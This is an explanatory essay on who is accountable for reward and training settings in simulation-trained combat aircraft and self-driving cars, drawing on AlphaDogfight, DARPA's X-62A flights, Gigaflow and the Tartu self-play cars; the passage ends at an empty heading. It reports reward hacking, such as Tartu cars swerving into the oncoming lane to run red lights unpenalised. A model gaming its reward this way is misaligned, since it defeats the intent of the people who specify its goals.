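# Accountability for design choices in simulation-based training of autonomous weapons and vehicles

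## What is decided when a machine is trained in a simulator

Simulation-based training produces control software for autonomous aircraft, drones and cars. Engineers build a virtual world in which a learning program practises controlling a simulated vehicle, gaining points for some results and losing them for others, until it scores well. Before training starts, someone has to decide what earns points, what ends a trial, who else is on the road or in the air, and which situations come up. A training design choice is a decision about the simulated training that changes what the machine learns to do. Such choices can determine how close a fighter aircraft flies to its opponent, or whether a car stops at an empty junction. A written rule on either point would normally need approval from a commander or a regulator, but engineers may set the same rule as a number in a settings file without anyone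 outside their team reviewing it.

### How the learning works

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. At each moment the simulated world has a state, which includes the positions and speeds of the vehicles, the colour of the lights and the shape of the road. The machine receives some or all of this state as its observation and picks an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The simulator computes the next state, a formula called the reward function calculates the reward for what just happened, and the process repeats. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

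In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the trained system in a real vehicle. The loop runs ten times per simulated second, and an episode lasts 20, 30 or 40 seconds. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches and loses points for hitting another vehicle or the edge of the road, or for crossing a red light.

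The learned rule that turns observations into actions is the policy (the word has nothing to do with government here). In the Tartu work it is a neural network, a large formula with some 600,000 adjustable numbers. The learning program starts from arbitrary numbers, measures how much reward the resulting behaviour collects, shifts the numbers towards whatever collected more, and repeats. Its target has an exact form, the expected discounted return, which Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, state in the standard way. Written out, it is:

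J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. The goal is to find the policy that collects the most reward on average, where a reward counts for a little less with every step it is delayed.

Someone also has to choose γ, the discount factor, which sets how much later outcomes count in training and so how far ahead the machine plans. At ten steps a second, a crash ten seconds ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one if γ is 0.99, and almost nothing if γ is 0.9. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes how a badly set planning horizon could make a car drive poorly even though nobody has written a rule about braking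 or speed. If the horizon is too short, the car may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. If it is too long, the car may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for congestion miles away.

Learning by trial and error requires a great many errors, which is the main reason for doing it in a simulator. One of the two Tartu networks trained on 630 years' worth of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. Nobody could safely collect that much driving on real streets. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulator from the company Applied Intuition, gives a second reason. Recorded driving is mostly routine and rarely includes the situations that largely determine whether a car is ready for the road, such as near misses with pedestrians or left turns through oncoming traffic. A simulator can produce these situations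 on demand, but it contains only what people put in it, and they also decide how often each situation occurs.

### The kinds of choice

Gilbert and colleagues sort a designer's decisions into four groups: the planning horizon, the rewards, the information the machine gets, and the presence of other learning machines. A finer list is more useful for asking who approved what, since different people may control different settings.

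- Reward terms and their weights. In the Tartu training the penalty for a collision grows with speed, so that hitting a car at 10 metres per second costs twice as much as rolling into it at walking pace or less.
- What ends an episode. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, end it at any major infraction, such as a collision, and the car forfeits whatever reward it could still have earned.
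- Physics and sensors. The first Tartu cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the team limited the grip of the tyres. TerraZero can add errors to what the vehicle senses; its developers leave that option off by default.
- Who else is present and how they behave. Wu and colleagues add parked cars, crash scenes, roadworks, jaywalkers and scripted drivers, some of them assertive and some cautious. In self-play, which means training a policy against or among copies of itself, the other drivers are only as varied as the training makes them.
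- How often each situation occurs. In half of the Tartu episodes all traffic lights are off.
- What the machine can observe. The Tartu cars receive the size and speed of a nearby object but no label for pedestrian or vehicle, because the perception software on the real car does not separate the two.
- The score by which developers select a version. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, propose a score that falls to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise lane alignment counts for 0.5, keeping to the centre for 0.3 and comfort for 0.2. A team that chose its release by this score would be putting lane discipline ahead of the passengers' stomachs.
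- Settings fixed at deployment. Reward conditioning means training one policy under many reward weights, so that a number can set its driving style later. Distelzweig and colleagues turn a single network into an aggressive, a normal or a cautious driver in this way.

Some of these choices look routine. In TerraZero, a new combination of road users, signals and vehicle dynamics is "a configuration change rather than a code change", which is convenient for research. But a company that reviews only code changes could miss an edit that alters how its cars drive.

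### Choices, omissions, bugs and behaviour without an author

A trained machine can do something unwelcome without anyone having decided that it should. The Tartu work has examples with several different origins. In one case, the team deliberately gave no penalty for driving over a stop line, because their map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in the city, and the team did not want the car to halt where it only has to give way.

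A machine's behaviour can also result from what its designers left out. When the team tested its cars in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, it left light poles out of what the cars observe, because CARLA describes a pole by a box that sticks out over the lane. The cars occasionally hit the poles. The team knew about this gap, so the omission was close to a choice. A less visible gap was a red-light line that covered only one lane. Some cars learned to drive around it. The same can happen in military training. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023), written at Airbus and in the German armed forces, warns that simulated units rewarded only for eliminating enemies may neglect casualties and objectives. A designer could write such a reward without having any view on casualties. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*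 (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), borrowing a phrase from earlier work, says that leaving an attribute out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it.

A software bug makes a program do something its author did not mean, as when a sign error turns a penalty into a reward. Training can also produce behaviour that nobody specified. The Tartu reward did not cover giving way to pedestrians, yet the car gave way in 85 per cent of the tests in which a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, mostly by passing behind. It gave way to only 39 per cent of pedestrians who stood waiting.

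Where a reviewer has to look depends on how a feature of the system arose. A deliberate choice can be read in the settings. Finding an omission requires asking what is missing, finding a bug requires comparing the program with its specification, and finding an unplanned behaviour requires testing the finished policy. If the company releases the policy after testers have seen an unplanned behaviour, somebody has decided to keep it.

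### Change one setting, retrain, compare

Engineers can find out whether a setting matters by changing it, keeping everything else the same, training again and comparing what the two policies do. Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation study when the change is to remove a component.

Changes to the reward formula sometimes have drastic effects. In *DriveMLP* (2026), removing the reward for speed lowered the score on a city-driving benchmark from 90.38 to 87.44, while using a raw distance in the formula instead of a rescaled one lowered it to 50.49. Few people outside the team would have guessed that the rescaling mattered so much. In *CAR-VLA* (2026), adding a reward term for the geometry of the planned path cut the progress score from 93.5 to 88.2 and raised the collision-avoidance score from 97.1 to 98.4. Traffic authorities argue in public about this kind of trade-off between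 safety and progress. The reward can also change driving style. In the racing experiments of *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), cars trained under an aggressive reward attempted far more overtaking and finished in better places than cars trained under a timid one.

A comparison can also show that a setting matters little. *Driving is a Game* (2025) varied the reward weights of its planning system and found little change in performance, although removing whole reward terms made it worse. So not every number in the file should be treated as a hidden rule.

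Two things complicate the test. First, training involves chance, so the same settings can yield quite different policies. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained an older system called Roach, its driving score was 22 points with a standard deviation of 14. Comparing a single run before a change with a single run after it would prove little, which is why the team averages five training runs for most experiments. Second, settings interact. The same team compared Roach's detailed reward with a much simpler one of their own. Which reward led to better driving depended on how many samples the program processed before each adjustment, a setting that most people would consider a computing detail. With 256 samples, the detailed reward did better, by 34 points to 21. With 1,024 samples, it did worse, by 2 to 38.

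At the Tartu scale, five training runs with a change and five without it would take one processor 80 to 100 days, which a manufacturer could easily manage. An outsider would have trouble getting the settings. Of ten research papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward function, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until they were satisfied with the behaviour. These findings suggest that developers routinely run a rough version of this test and write little of it down, although the papers were academic and dated from 2021 or earlier, and a manufacturer may keep better records.

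### Simulation that trains and simulation that proves

Developers also use simulators to show that a finished machine is safe. This evidential simulation may use the same software as training, but it measures the policy and leaves it fixed, while training changes it.

Distelzweig and colleagues trained driving policies by self-play and then counted the collisions that the policies caused in 1,000 difficult traffic scenes. Among drivers like those from training, the collision rate was close to zero. Among drivers that followed a simple published model of car-following, it was about ten times higher, and more training, up to 100 billion steps, did not reliably reduce it. The near-zero figure is correct, but it is little evidence of how the policies would perform among unfamiliar drivers. To avoid relying on results from the training simulator, Jaeger and colleagues trained in a version of CARLA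 that they had modified for speed and evaluated with the original code.

An authority that inspects only the evidential simulation does not see how the car was trained. It may learn that the car rarely crashes without learning what the designers rewarded it for doing. Testing and training are also not completely separate, because test results can shape the machine. If developers try twenty versions and release the one with the best test score, the weights that score gives to different outcomes should count as training design choices.

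### Approving and answering

Accountability, moral responsibility and liability are easily confused when a machine trained in a simulator does harm. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise, which depends on what a person knew, intended and could have done. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm.

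Suppose an engineer at a car maker halves the penalty for passing close to cyclists because the cars keep hesitating behind them. The engineer warns in writing that the change needs more testing. A manager with a launch date to meet overrules the warning, and a car injures a cyclist. The company meets its liability by paying compensation. Most of the blame falls on the manager, who pays nothing. If no board, regulator or court could ever require anyone to explain the halved penalty, nobody was accountable for it, even though the company paid. A company could also be accountable without being liable, if it explained every setting to a regulator fully and in advance but owed the cyclist nothing under the local law.

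If the company had issued a written instruction that its cars may pass cyclists at half the usual distance, someone would have had to sign it. Gilbert and colleagues observe that specifying rewards "often amounts to a decision of public policy", and two employees made a small decision of that kind when they halved the penalty. Who must approve a number in a training file when it has the same effect as a rule, and who is accountable for it?

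## Training choices in simulated air combat

The AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between software pilots, show in unusual detail how numbers in a training file can determine how close a fighter flies to its opponent. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the trials from September 2019 to August 2020. Eight teams wrote programs to fly a simulated F-16 in dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft within sight of each other. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the event, which *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White et al., 2022) describes. Lockheed Martin's team came second and published its reward formulas in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2023), so outsiders can compare the formulas with how its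 aircraft flew.

### The damage rule

The simulated F-16s fire no bullets. An aircraft loses health while it is inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extends from its opponent's nose, provided that the distance d between the two is from 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second is:

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

This gives 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet, so one second of accurate aim at the shorter distance does as much damage as two seconds at the longer one. The effect is stronger in a head-on pass. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at a steady speed, and one holds its aim until it turns away at distance d. The total damage it inflicts is a fraction D² of what it would have inflicted by holding its aim until 500 feet. Turning away at 2,000 feet yields 16 per cent of the available damage and turning away at 1,000 feet yields 64 per cent, so training on this rule favours aircraft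 that hold their course.

It is unclear whether the simulator modelled mid-air collisions. Pope and colleagues list the ways an engagement could end: 300 seconds pass, gun damage brings an aircraft's health to zero, or an aircraft drops below a floor of 1,000 feet and loses. Neither they nor DeMay and colleagues mention collisions. If the list is complete, two aircraft could fly through each other and keep fighting. The gun does no damage below 500 feet, so an aircraft gains nothing by coming closer than that, but the rule does not penalise it for doing so.

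The winning team, a small company called Heron Systems, flew accordingly. Its aircraft turned towards the opponent at once, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). Training rules normally forbid human pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on in practice combat. These rules prevent accidents, but keeping a distance also matters in real combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris. Heron beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the final and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, by 5 to 0. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success in the final largely to its forward gun attacks.

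The organisers' score counted accurate hits at close range, and Heron's aircraft delivered them. This probably should not be called reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. The score included no penalty for a near miss. Whoever wrote the damage rule may have had no view on minimum separation, but the rule had much the same effect as an order to ignore it.

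Ben Bell, a senior engineer at Heron, told Sandboxx News in *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that Heron's program gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and to limiting its own risk. It would therefore accept a 51 per cent chance of a kill. If a fight can end only in a kill, which earns 1 point, or in the loss of one's own aircraft, which deducts w points, attacking has a positive expected score whenever the chance of a kill exceeds w/(1 + w). With equal weights the threshold is 50 per cent, with w = 3 it is 75 per cent, and with w = 9 it is 90 per cent. Bell said that Heron could make the program value its own safety more highly. Heron's choice of equal weights had the same effect as ordering pilots to attack at 51 per cent odds, an order that an officer would have to defend.

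### Three reward formulas from Lockheed Martin

An untrained program hardly ever scores under the damage rule, because it has to point its nose within one degree of the opponent at the right distance. Lockheed Martin's engineers addressed this with reward shaping, in which the designer adds intermediate rewards to guide learning towards the final goal. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages unintended behaviour. They trained their own strongest program through self-play and a sequence of gradually harder tasks. This avoids the intermediate rewards, but the program still learns from the damage rule, so the simulator's developers have more say over how it fights.

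The Lockheed Martin team trained three policies with different rewards, then a fourth that selects, ten times a second, which of the three flies the aircraft.

| Policy | Reward for being behind the opponent | Gun weight at 2,900 ft | Gun weight at 1,950 ft | Gun weight at 1,000 ft | Starting positions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Yes | 3 | 3 | 3 | Half random, half with one aircraft in the other's gun range |
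| Conservative shooter | No | 3 | 3 | 3 | All with one aircraft in the other's gun range |
| Aggressive shooter | No | 2 | 3 | 4 | All with one aircraft in the other's gun range |

The control-zone policy tries to settle behind the opponent, where the opponent cannot shake it off. One term in its reward depends on the relative position of the two aircraft. Putting numbers into the formula gives about +1 for pointing straight at the opponent from directly behind and about −1 for doing so from directly ahead. For the two shooter policies, the engineers replaced this term with one that depends only on where the aircraft's own nose points, so a head-on approach was no longer penalized. They also left out a penalty for following the opponent too closely. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head on. Removing the position term was enough to allow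 head-on attacks, without a rule explicitly permitting them.

The two shooters differ only in how the reward for a gun hit and the penalty for taking one vary with distance. The aggressive shooter takes the most damaging shots and leaves itself open to a counter-attack, while the conservative one tries to stay in a scoring position even if it scores little. The team matched both against its own more complete programs. Against aggressive opponents, the conservative shooter won 28 matches in 100 on average and the aggressive one won 19. Against the most defensive opponents, each won 22. These figures come from one trained copy of each shooter, and another training run might have given a different gap.

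A further factor, not shown in the table, reduces the reward for a gun hit at short range. It halves the reward at 1,000 feet and cuts it to about 2 per cent at 800 feet. The aggressive shooter therefore earned the most reward at about 1,200 feet, whereas the contest awarded the most damage at 500 feet. In the final, Lockheed Martin's aircraft seemed to break off its attacks inside 800 feet to prepare for the next exchange, while Heron's kept attacking and often survived with little health left.

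Pope and colleagues suspect a different setting. They had raised the health of both aircraft tenfold during training to give the shooters more practice within gun range. This made fights last longer, so an aircraft that let a damaged opponent go could usually expect another chance, which it did not get in the contest. The policy also could not observe how much health its opponent had left. The team concluded that it had "inadvertently" taught the aircraft to give away near victories. The fading gun reward could also explain the behaviour, since it takes effect at the same distance. Retraining with one setting changed at a time would show which mattered more, but the paper reports no such test.

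The published formulas may not match what the program calculated. The penalty for being in the opponent's gunsight has a minus sign in front and a weight of −3, so as written it gives the aircraft about 3 points for being shot at. The penalty for following too closely, as written, applies only beyond about 800 feet. These are probably misprints, because the trained aircraft evaded gunfire well, but a reviewer would need the code to rule out a sign error in the program itself.

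### Who tuned the rewards

Engineers adjusted the reward functions until they liked the result. A former pilot and an Air Force officer influenced the weights by commenting on the behaviour they saw in "a few playbacks", and fighter pilots had earlier advised on the control-zone formula. The paper mentions no minimum separation that the aircraft had to respect and nobody who had to approve the final numbers. This procedure is unremarkable for a research contest but would be weak for an aircraft that will fly near people.

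To choose which version to enter, the team played each candidate 100 times against each of three opponents and submitted the one with the highest total of wins minus losses. By this measure, a version that wins 60 fights and loses 20 is as good as one that wins 40, loses none and draws the rest. That is acceptable in a contest, but an air force might well prefer the version that loses no aircraft.

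When the engineers moved the finished policies to different graphics chips, identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about a millionth, probably because the chips round numbers differently. A policy acts 50 times per simulated second, so the differences accumulated and turned some wins into losses. The team retrained all the policies with inputs cut off after six decimal places and outputs after two. Anyone who approves a policy after testing it on one chip should therefore ask which chip the aircraft will carry.

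Lockheed Martin's aircraft also beat a human pilot 5–0. These victories are weaker evidence of skill in real combat than they seem. The programs received the opponent's position and speed at every moment, without sensor error. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset, which Bell considered a handicap, but the pilot also felt none of the forces of a hard turn.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

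AlphaDogfight was a precursor to a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, which put learned policies into a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers first loaded their software into the X-62A in December 2022. In 2023, the X-62A under software control flew its first dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

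Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told reporters that the software consistently beat human pilots in the early simulations. But those simulations included no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by exceeding its structural limits, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Some of the simulated victories may therefore have depended on turns that would have damaged a real F-16. The developers added the limits before live flight. Hefron did not explain how, which matters because a penalty in the reward only discourages overloading the airframe, whereas a hard limit in the flight software prevents it whatever the policy has learned.

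Changes continued during the flight tests. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports over 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Kohler presents the 21 flights as the whole campaign, while the magazine says they all took place before the dogfights. The line count covers more than training, so it cannot be used to work out how often anyone altered a reward. The magazine adds that the teams learned to load a revised program from laptops beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off. A committee that met once a month could not have reviewed changes at that pace.

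As another safeguard for the test pilots, safety pilots sat in the aircraft and could switch the software off, though they never had to do so during the dogfights. Their presence mattered a great deal because, as Defense Advancement noted in *Program Aims to Transform AI in Aerospace*, there was no route yet to certify machine learning for flight-critical use. DARPA also said that the software broke no training rules, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Whether or not these rules count as doctrine, Heron's simulated aircraft would have broken the same kind of rules in nearly every fight.

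The clean record shows that developers can get learned policies to fly within such limits, at least under test conditions. It does not show whether the policy learned to keep its distance or whether the surrounding software and the design of the tests kept the aircraft within the limits. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, told The Debrief that the X-62A's "unique safety features" had allowed the team to take more technical risk. The closest approach that Kohler reports is 2,000 feet, four times the usual minimum for human pilots, so the published results give little evidence of how the policy would behave near the limit. The outcomes of the dogfights are classified.

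The tests were also much simpler than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance* (2025), which introduces a new simulator for such research, notes that the X-62A had no real-world sensors and met no uncooperative adversaries. Sensors and uncooperative adversaries account for a large part of the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between behaviour in the simulator and in the world. A policy that gives way to a friendly test pilot at a known position might not do so when its radar shows two uncertain contacts.

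### Kills against friendly losses

When a simulation has more than two aircraft, the designer also has to decide how heavily to penalize shooting down a friendly aircraft. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), from a Swiss research institute and the Swiss defence procurement agency, give their point values in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulator, a kill earns between 1 and 2 points, depending on the angle of attack and the ammunition used. Losing one's own aircraft or destroying a friendly one deducts 2 points. The researchers intended the penalties to exceed the reward so that a kill would not make up for either failure, but a kill worth the full 2 points exactly cancels the penalty.

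The penalty for flying off the edge of the map is 5 points, two and a half times the penalty for killing a comrade. The team set it higher because aircraft leave the map less often and they wanted the penalty to be large enough to affect learning, not because they considered leaving the map worse. Such weights are hard to review because a weight may reflect how much an outcome matters or only compensate for how rarely it occurs in training, and the settings file does not distinguish the two.

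The team then tried a stricter rule, under which an aircraft shot down by a friendly one also lost 2 points. In two-against-two fights, friendly fire became less common, but more fights ended in a draw. The team kept the laxer rule, reasoning that "accepting the risk of friendly fire can still enhance combat performance". They were exploring tactics in a two-dimensional simulator, and nobody was in danger. In a weapons programme, the same choice would mean accepting more deaths on one's own side in return for more victories, and one would expect a named senior officer to approve it.

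*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from largely the same group, uses a different ratio. Its attack policy earns between 1 and 10 points for a kill, with the most for an attack from behind, and loses 5 if its aircraft crashes or the enemy shoots it down. By the same arithmetic as for Heron, an attack from behind has a positive expected score when its chance of success is above 33 per cent, while an attack from the least favourable angle needs a chance above 83 per cent. The paper does not explain why a kill can earn twice as many points as the loss of an aircraft takes away.

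The formula also has no term for friendly fire. The attack policy trains in one-on-one fights and observes only its own aircraft and the nearest enemy, so it cannot tell whether a friendly aircraft is in its line of fire. A separate commander policy, which does observe the nearest friendly aircraft, chooses when to attack, but its reward has no term for friendly fire either. The commander in the earlier paper also receives no penalty when one of its aircraft shoots down another. These omissions look like simplifications for research rather than a judgment that friendly fire is acceptable, but a developer who reused the code in a weapon would inherit them.

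Engineers are poorly placed to set the ratio alone, because the right value depends on what the aircraft is for. Peter Singer, who writes about military robotics, suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that software-flown aircraft could draw enemy fire away from human pilots. An aircraft used this way should have a low penalty for its own loss and a very high one for the loss of a crewed aircraft. The Swiss formulas do not distinguish between crewed and uncrewed friendly aircraft. The people who command both the drones and the pilots should decide how many drones an air force is willing to lose to protect one pilot.

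But an officer cannot simply dictate the weights either, because an officer who asked for a penalty of 10 would have little idea what behaviour would follow. Raising a penalty can produce an aircraft that avoids fighting altogether. *ACE*, Greco's master's thesis from Milan about a dogfight simulator unrelated to the DARPA programme, describes how badly structured rewards lead to safe orbiting or indecisive chasing. It also reports that results became more sensitive to the details of the reward as the simulation became more realistic.

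Under a better division of labour, the air force would decide on outcomes, such as the highest acceptable rate of friendly fire and the lowest chance of success at which an aircraft may attack. The engineers would then look for weights that produce those outcomes and show the air force how many fights the aircraft would lose or draw under each option. The Swiss comparison of two penalties is a small example of the evidence an officer would need, but its rates come from a simulator, so the air force would have to check them in flight before relying on them.

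### What makers of combat drones disclose

The US Air Force expects to field more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) say that the programme draws on principles closely related to reinforcement learning with several aircraft, but they do not say that the drones learned to fight this way. No maker of a combat drone in service or close to it appears to have published the reward function, the mix of training scenarios or the conditions that end a training episode.

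Lockheed Martin's paper comes closest to such a disclosure. The company, a large arms manufacturer, published its weights and admitted its mistakes, but the system it described was a contest entry. The team wrote that it was adapting the work for full-scale deployment, with imperfect information and other types of aircraft, including the F-22. The formulas for those later versions could be quite different.

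Developers have a good reason not to publish the weights of a weapon in service. An enemy who knew that an aircraft breaks off its attacks inside 800 feet would close to within 500 feet, much as Heron did without being told. That reason does not justify withholding the weights from an official with a security clearance or from the air force that is buying the aircraft.

Academic research is a limited substitute. Pierron and Lahire counted 3 papers with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title in 2017, 48 in 2023 and 38 in 2024. Their survey lists transfer to real aircraft among the unsolved problems, and some of the research uses simulators that outsiders cannot inspect. Most of the published work discussed here concerns short-range gunfights with perfect information, so a tendency to attack head-on may be poor evidence of how a drone that fires missiles from 30 miles away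 would behave. The effect of a missing reward term on behaviour is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the learning method rather than the weapon.

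## Training choices in simulated driving

The public record is fuller for research on self-driving cars than for research on air combat, because several teams have published their reward formulas and counts of their cars' mistakes. Most of these teams use self-play, in which every car in the simulated traffic runs the same policy. The designers don't have to script other drivers or record human ones, so they convey their view of good driving to the car almost entirely through settings.

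### Gigaflow and reward conditioning

Much of the recent work follows Gigaflow, a simulator that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. These road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in a training run of under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The finished policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road.

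For comparison, the paper gives a human figure of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash in the United States. The test conditions favoured the software. In the Gigaflow test, all 50 vehicles in each world ran the same policy with its safest settings, and all were at least 1.5 metres wide, so there were no cyclists or pedestrians. The team also made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side to the policy. The policy received positions and speeds as data, so it did not have to interpret camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait until someone has transferred such policies to it.

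Gigaflow controls every driver with a copy of the same network, so the traffic could easily become too uniform to teach much. It creates variety by reward conditioning, drawing a separate set of reward weights for each road user at the start of each episode. The base penalty for a collision ranges from 0 to 3 points and the penalty for crossing a red light from 0 to 1, while reaching a goal earns 1 point. The policy observes its own weights but not those of other road users. One network therefore learns to drive under both heavy and negligible collision penalties. Some of the resulting drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. At times, the team also blinded up to 5 per cent of drivers to other vehicles, and it had up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments.

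The weights can be adjusted after training, without retraining the policy. Lowering the red-light weight, for example, makes the policy more willing to run red lights. A company that installed such a policy in a car would be shipping a system capable of both careful and reckless driving, and the values of a dozen weights would determine how the car drove.

Settings outside the reward formula can matter just as much. Red lights in Gigaflow never last longer than ten seconds, because the designers knew that discounting makes a policy favour earlier rewards. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a ten-second wait lowers the present value of a goal by about 3 per cent and a one-minute wait lowers it by about 18 per cent. If only a single goal and the red-light penalty counted, running a ten-second light would benefit only drivers whose penalty is below 0.03. Running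 a one-minute light would benefit every driver whose penalty is below 0.18, about six times as many. The trained cars still waited at much longer lights in outside tests, probably because the policy reacts only to the current scene and doesn't track how long it has waited. A reviewer who read the reward formula but not the timing of the lights would have missed the reason the cars stop.

### The Tartu cars

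At the University of Tartu, Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system with PufferDrive, an open-source simulator. Their map has 436 kilometres of lanes, with roundabouts, small residential streets and junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. Each episode takes place in a random 200-by-200-metre square of the city. It contains 32 vehicles ranging in size from a bicycle to a bus, up to 48 more standing at the roadside, and pedestrians who cross on fixed paths without reacting to the cars. Every vehicle gets a route of up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart at the speed limit.

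Besides the points for waypoints and the penalties for collisions and red lights, the cars receive small rewards for moving, facing along the lane and keeping near its centre. They receive a small penalty whenever they brake, accelerate or corner harder than 3 metres per second squared. Most reward weights vary from car to car, as in Gigaflow. A crash ends a car's run only if the car's collision weight is at least 0.5, so cars with lower weights can crash and continue collecting points.

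The team trained two networks for about the same time. One had a simple design and completed 630 years of practice. The other was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and completed only 57 years because it takes more computing. For the tests, the researchers set the penalty weights to the top of their training ranges, so the cars should have been about as careful as the training allowed. The table compares the Transformer with Gigaflow on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score, from 0 to 100, is based on how much of the route a car completes, with deductions for infractions.

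| CARLA routes | Driving score, Tartu | Driving score, Gigaflow | Red-light violation rate, Tartu | Red-light violation rate, Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 testing routes | 29 | 93 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| LAV | 17 | 99 | 3.66 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 23 | 92 | 2.82 | 0.04 |

Most of the lost points came from unfinished routes and broken traffic rules. The researchers watched recordings of the violations to find the causes. Collisions do not explain the gap, since the Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

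The team looked at 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent of them, the car had no other vehicle to interact with. In 24 per cent, it stopped to give way, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, about 16 cases, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The team had left out a penalty for crossing stop lines because most stop lines in Tartu mark yield signs. In CARLA's towns, cars must stop at stop signs, so leaving out the penalty led to repeated traffic offences.

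The stop lines had little effect even as yield signs. The team built 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. None of them collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars and repeated the test, the outcome changed in only one situation. The policy had apparently learned to negotiate without using the lines. A reward for yielding might correct this, but the researchers have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded. Such an omission reflects the limits of what engineers can measure, so it is weak evidence of what they want.

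The Transformer's red-light violations had two causes. Of the 110 that the team inspected, about 84 per cent occurred because the two simulators define a violation differently. The Tartu simulator penalises a car if its body touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red before the car has driven fully into the junction, even if the car has already crossed the line. Either definition would work as a traffic rule, but if a developer trained cars under one and sold them in a country that enforced the other, the cars would regularly break the law.

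The other 16 per cent, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The car pulled into the oncoming lane, which the red-light line does not cover, and drove through on red without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, which would close the gap. Whether a court would call the gap a defect is a matter of civil liability.

A rule like this does not always produce cars that run red lights. As far as the Tartu team can tell, Gigaflow modelled and penalised red lights in a very similar way, and its cars hardly ever ran them. Nobody has established why. Gigaflow's network is about ten times larger, had 9,500 years of practice compared with 57, and trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, so any of these differences could be responsible. A loophole lets a behaviour earn more reward, but a particular training run may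 not find it. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that the reward has no loophole, because a later run with the same reward could still find one.

The published description of Gigaflow is also inconsistent about whether training penalized running stop signs. The main text mentions penalties for running red lights or stop signs, but the appendix describes a penalty only for crossing a stop line at a red light. Sisask and colleagues, who set out to copy the system, noticed the conflict and had to guess which version was right. Gigaflow committed very few stop-sign violations in CARLA, which may mean that the stop-sign penalty existed.

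### When running a red light pays

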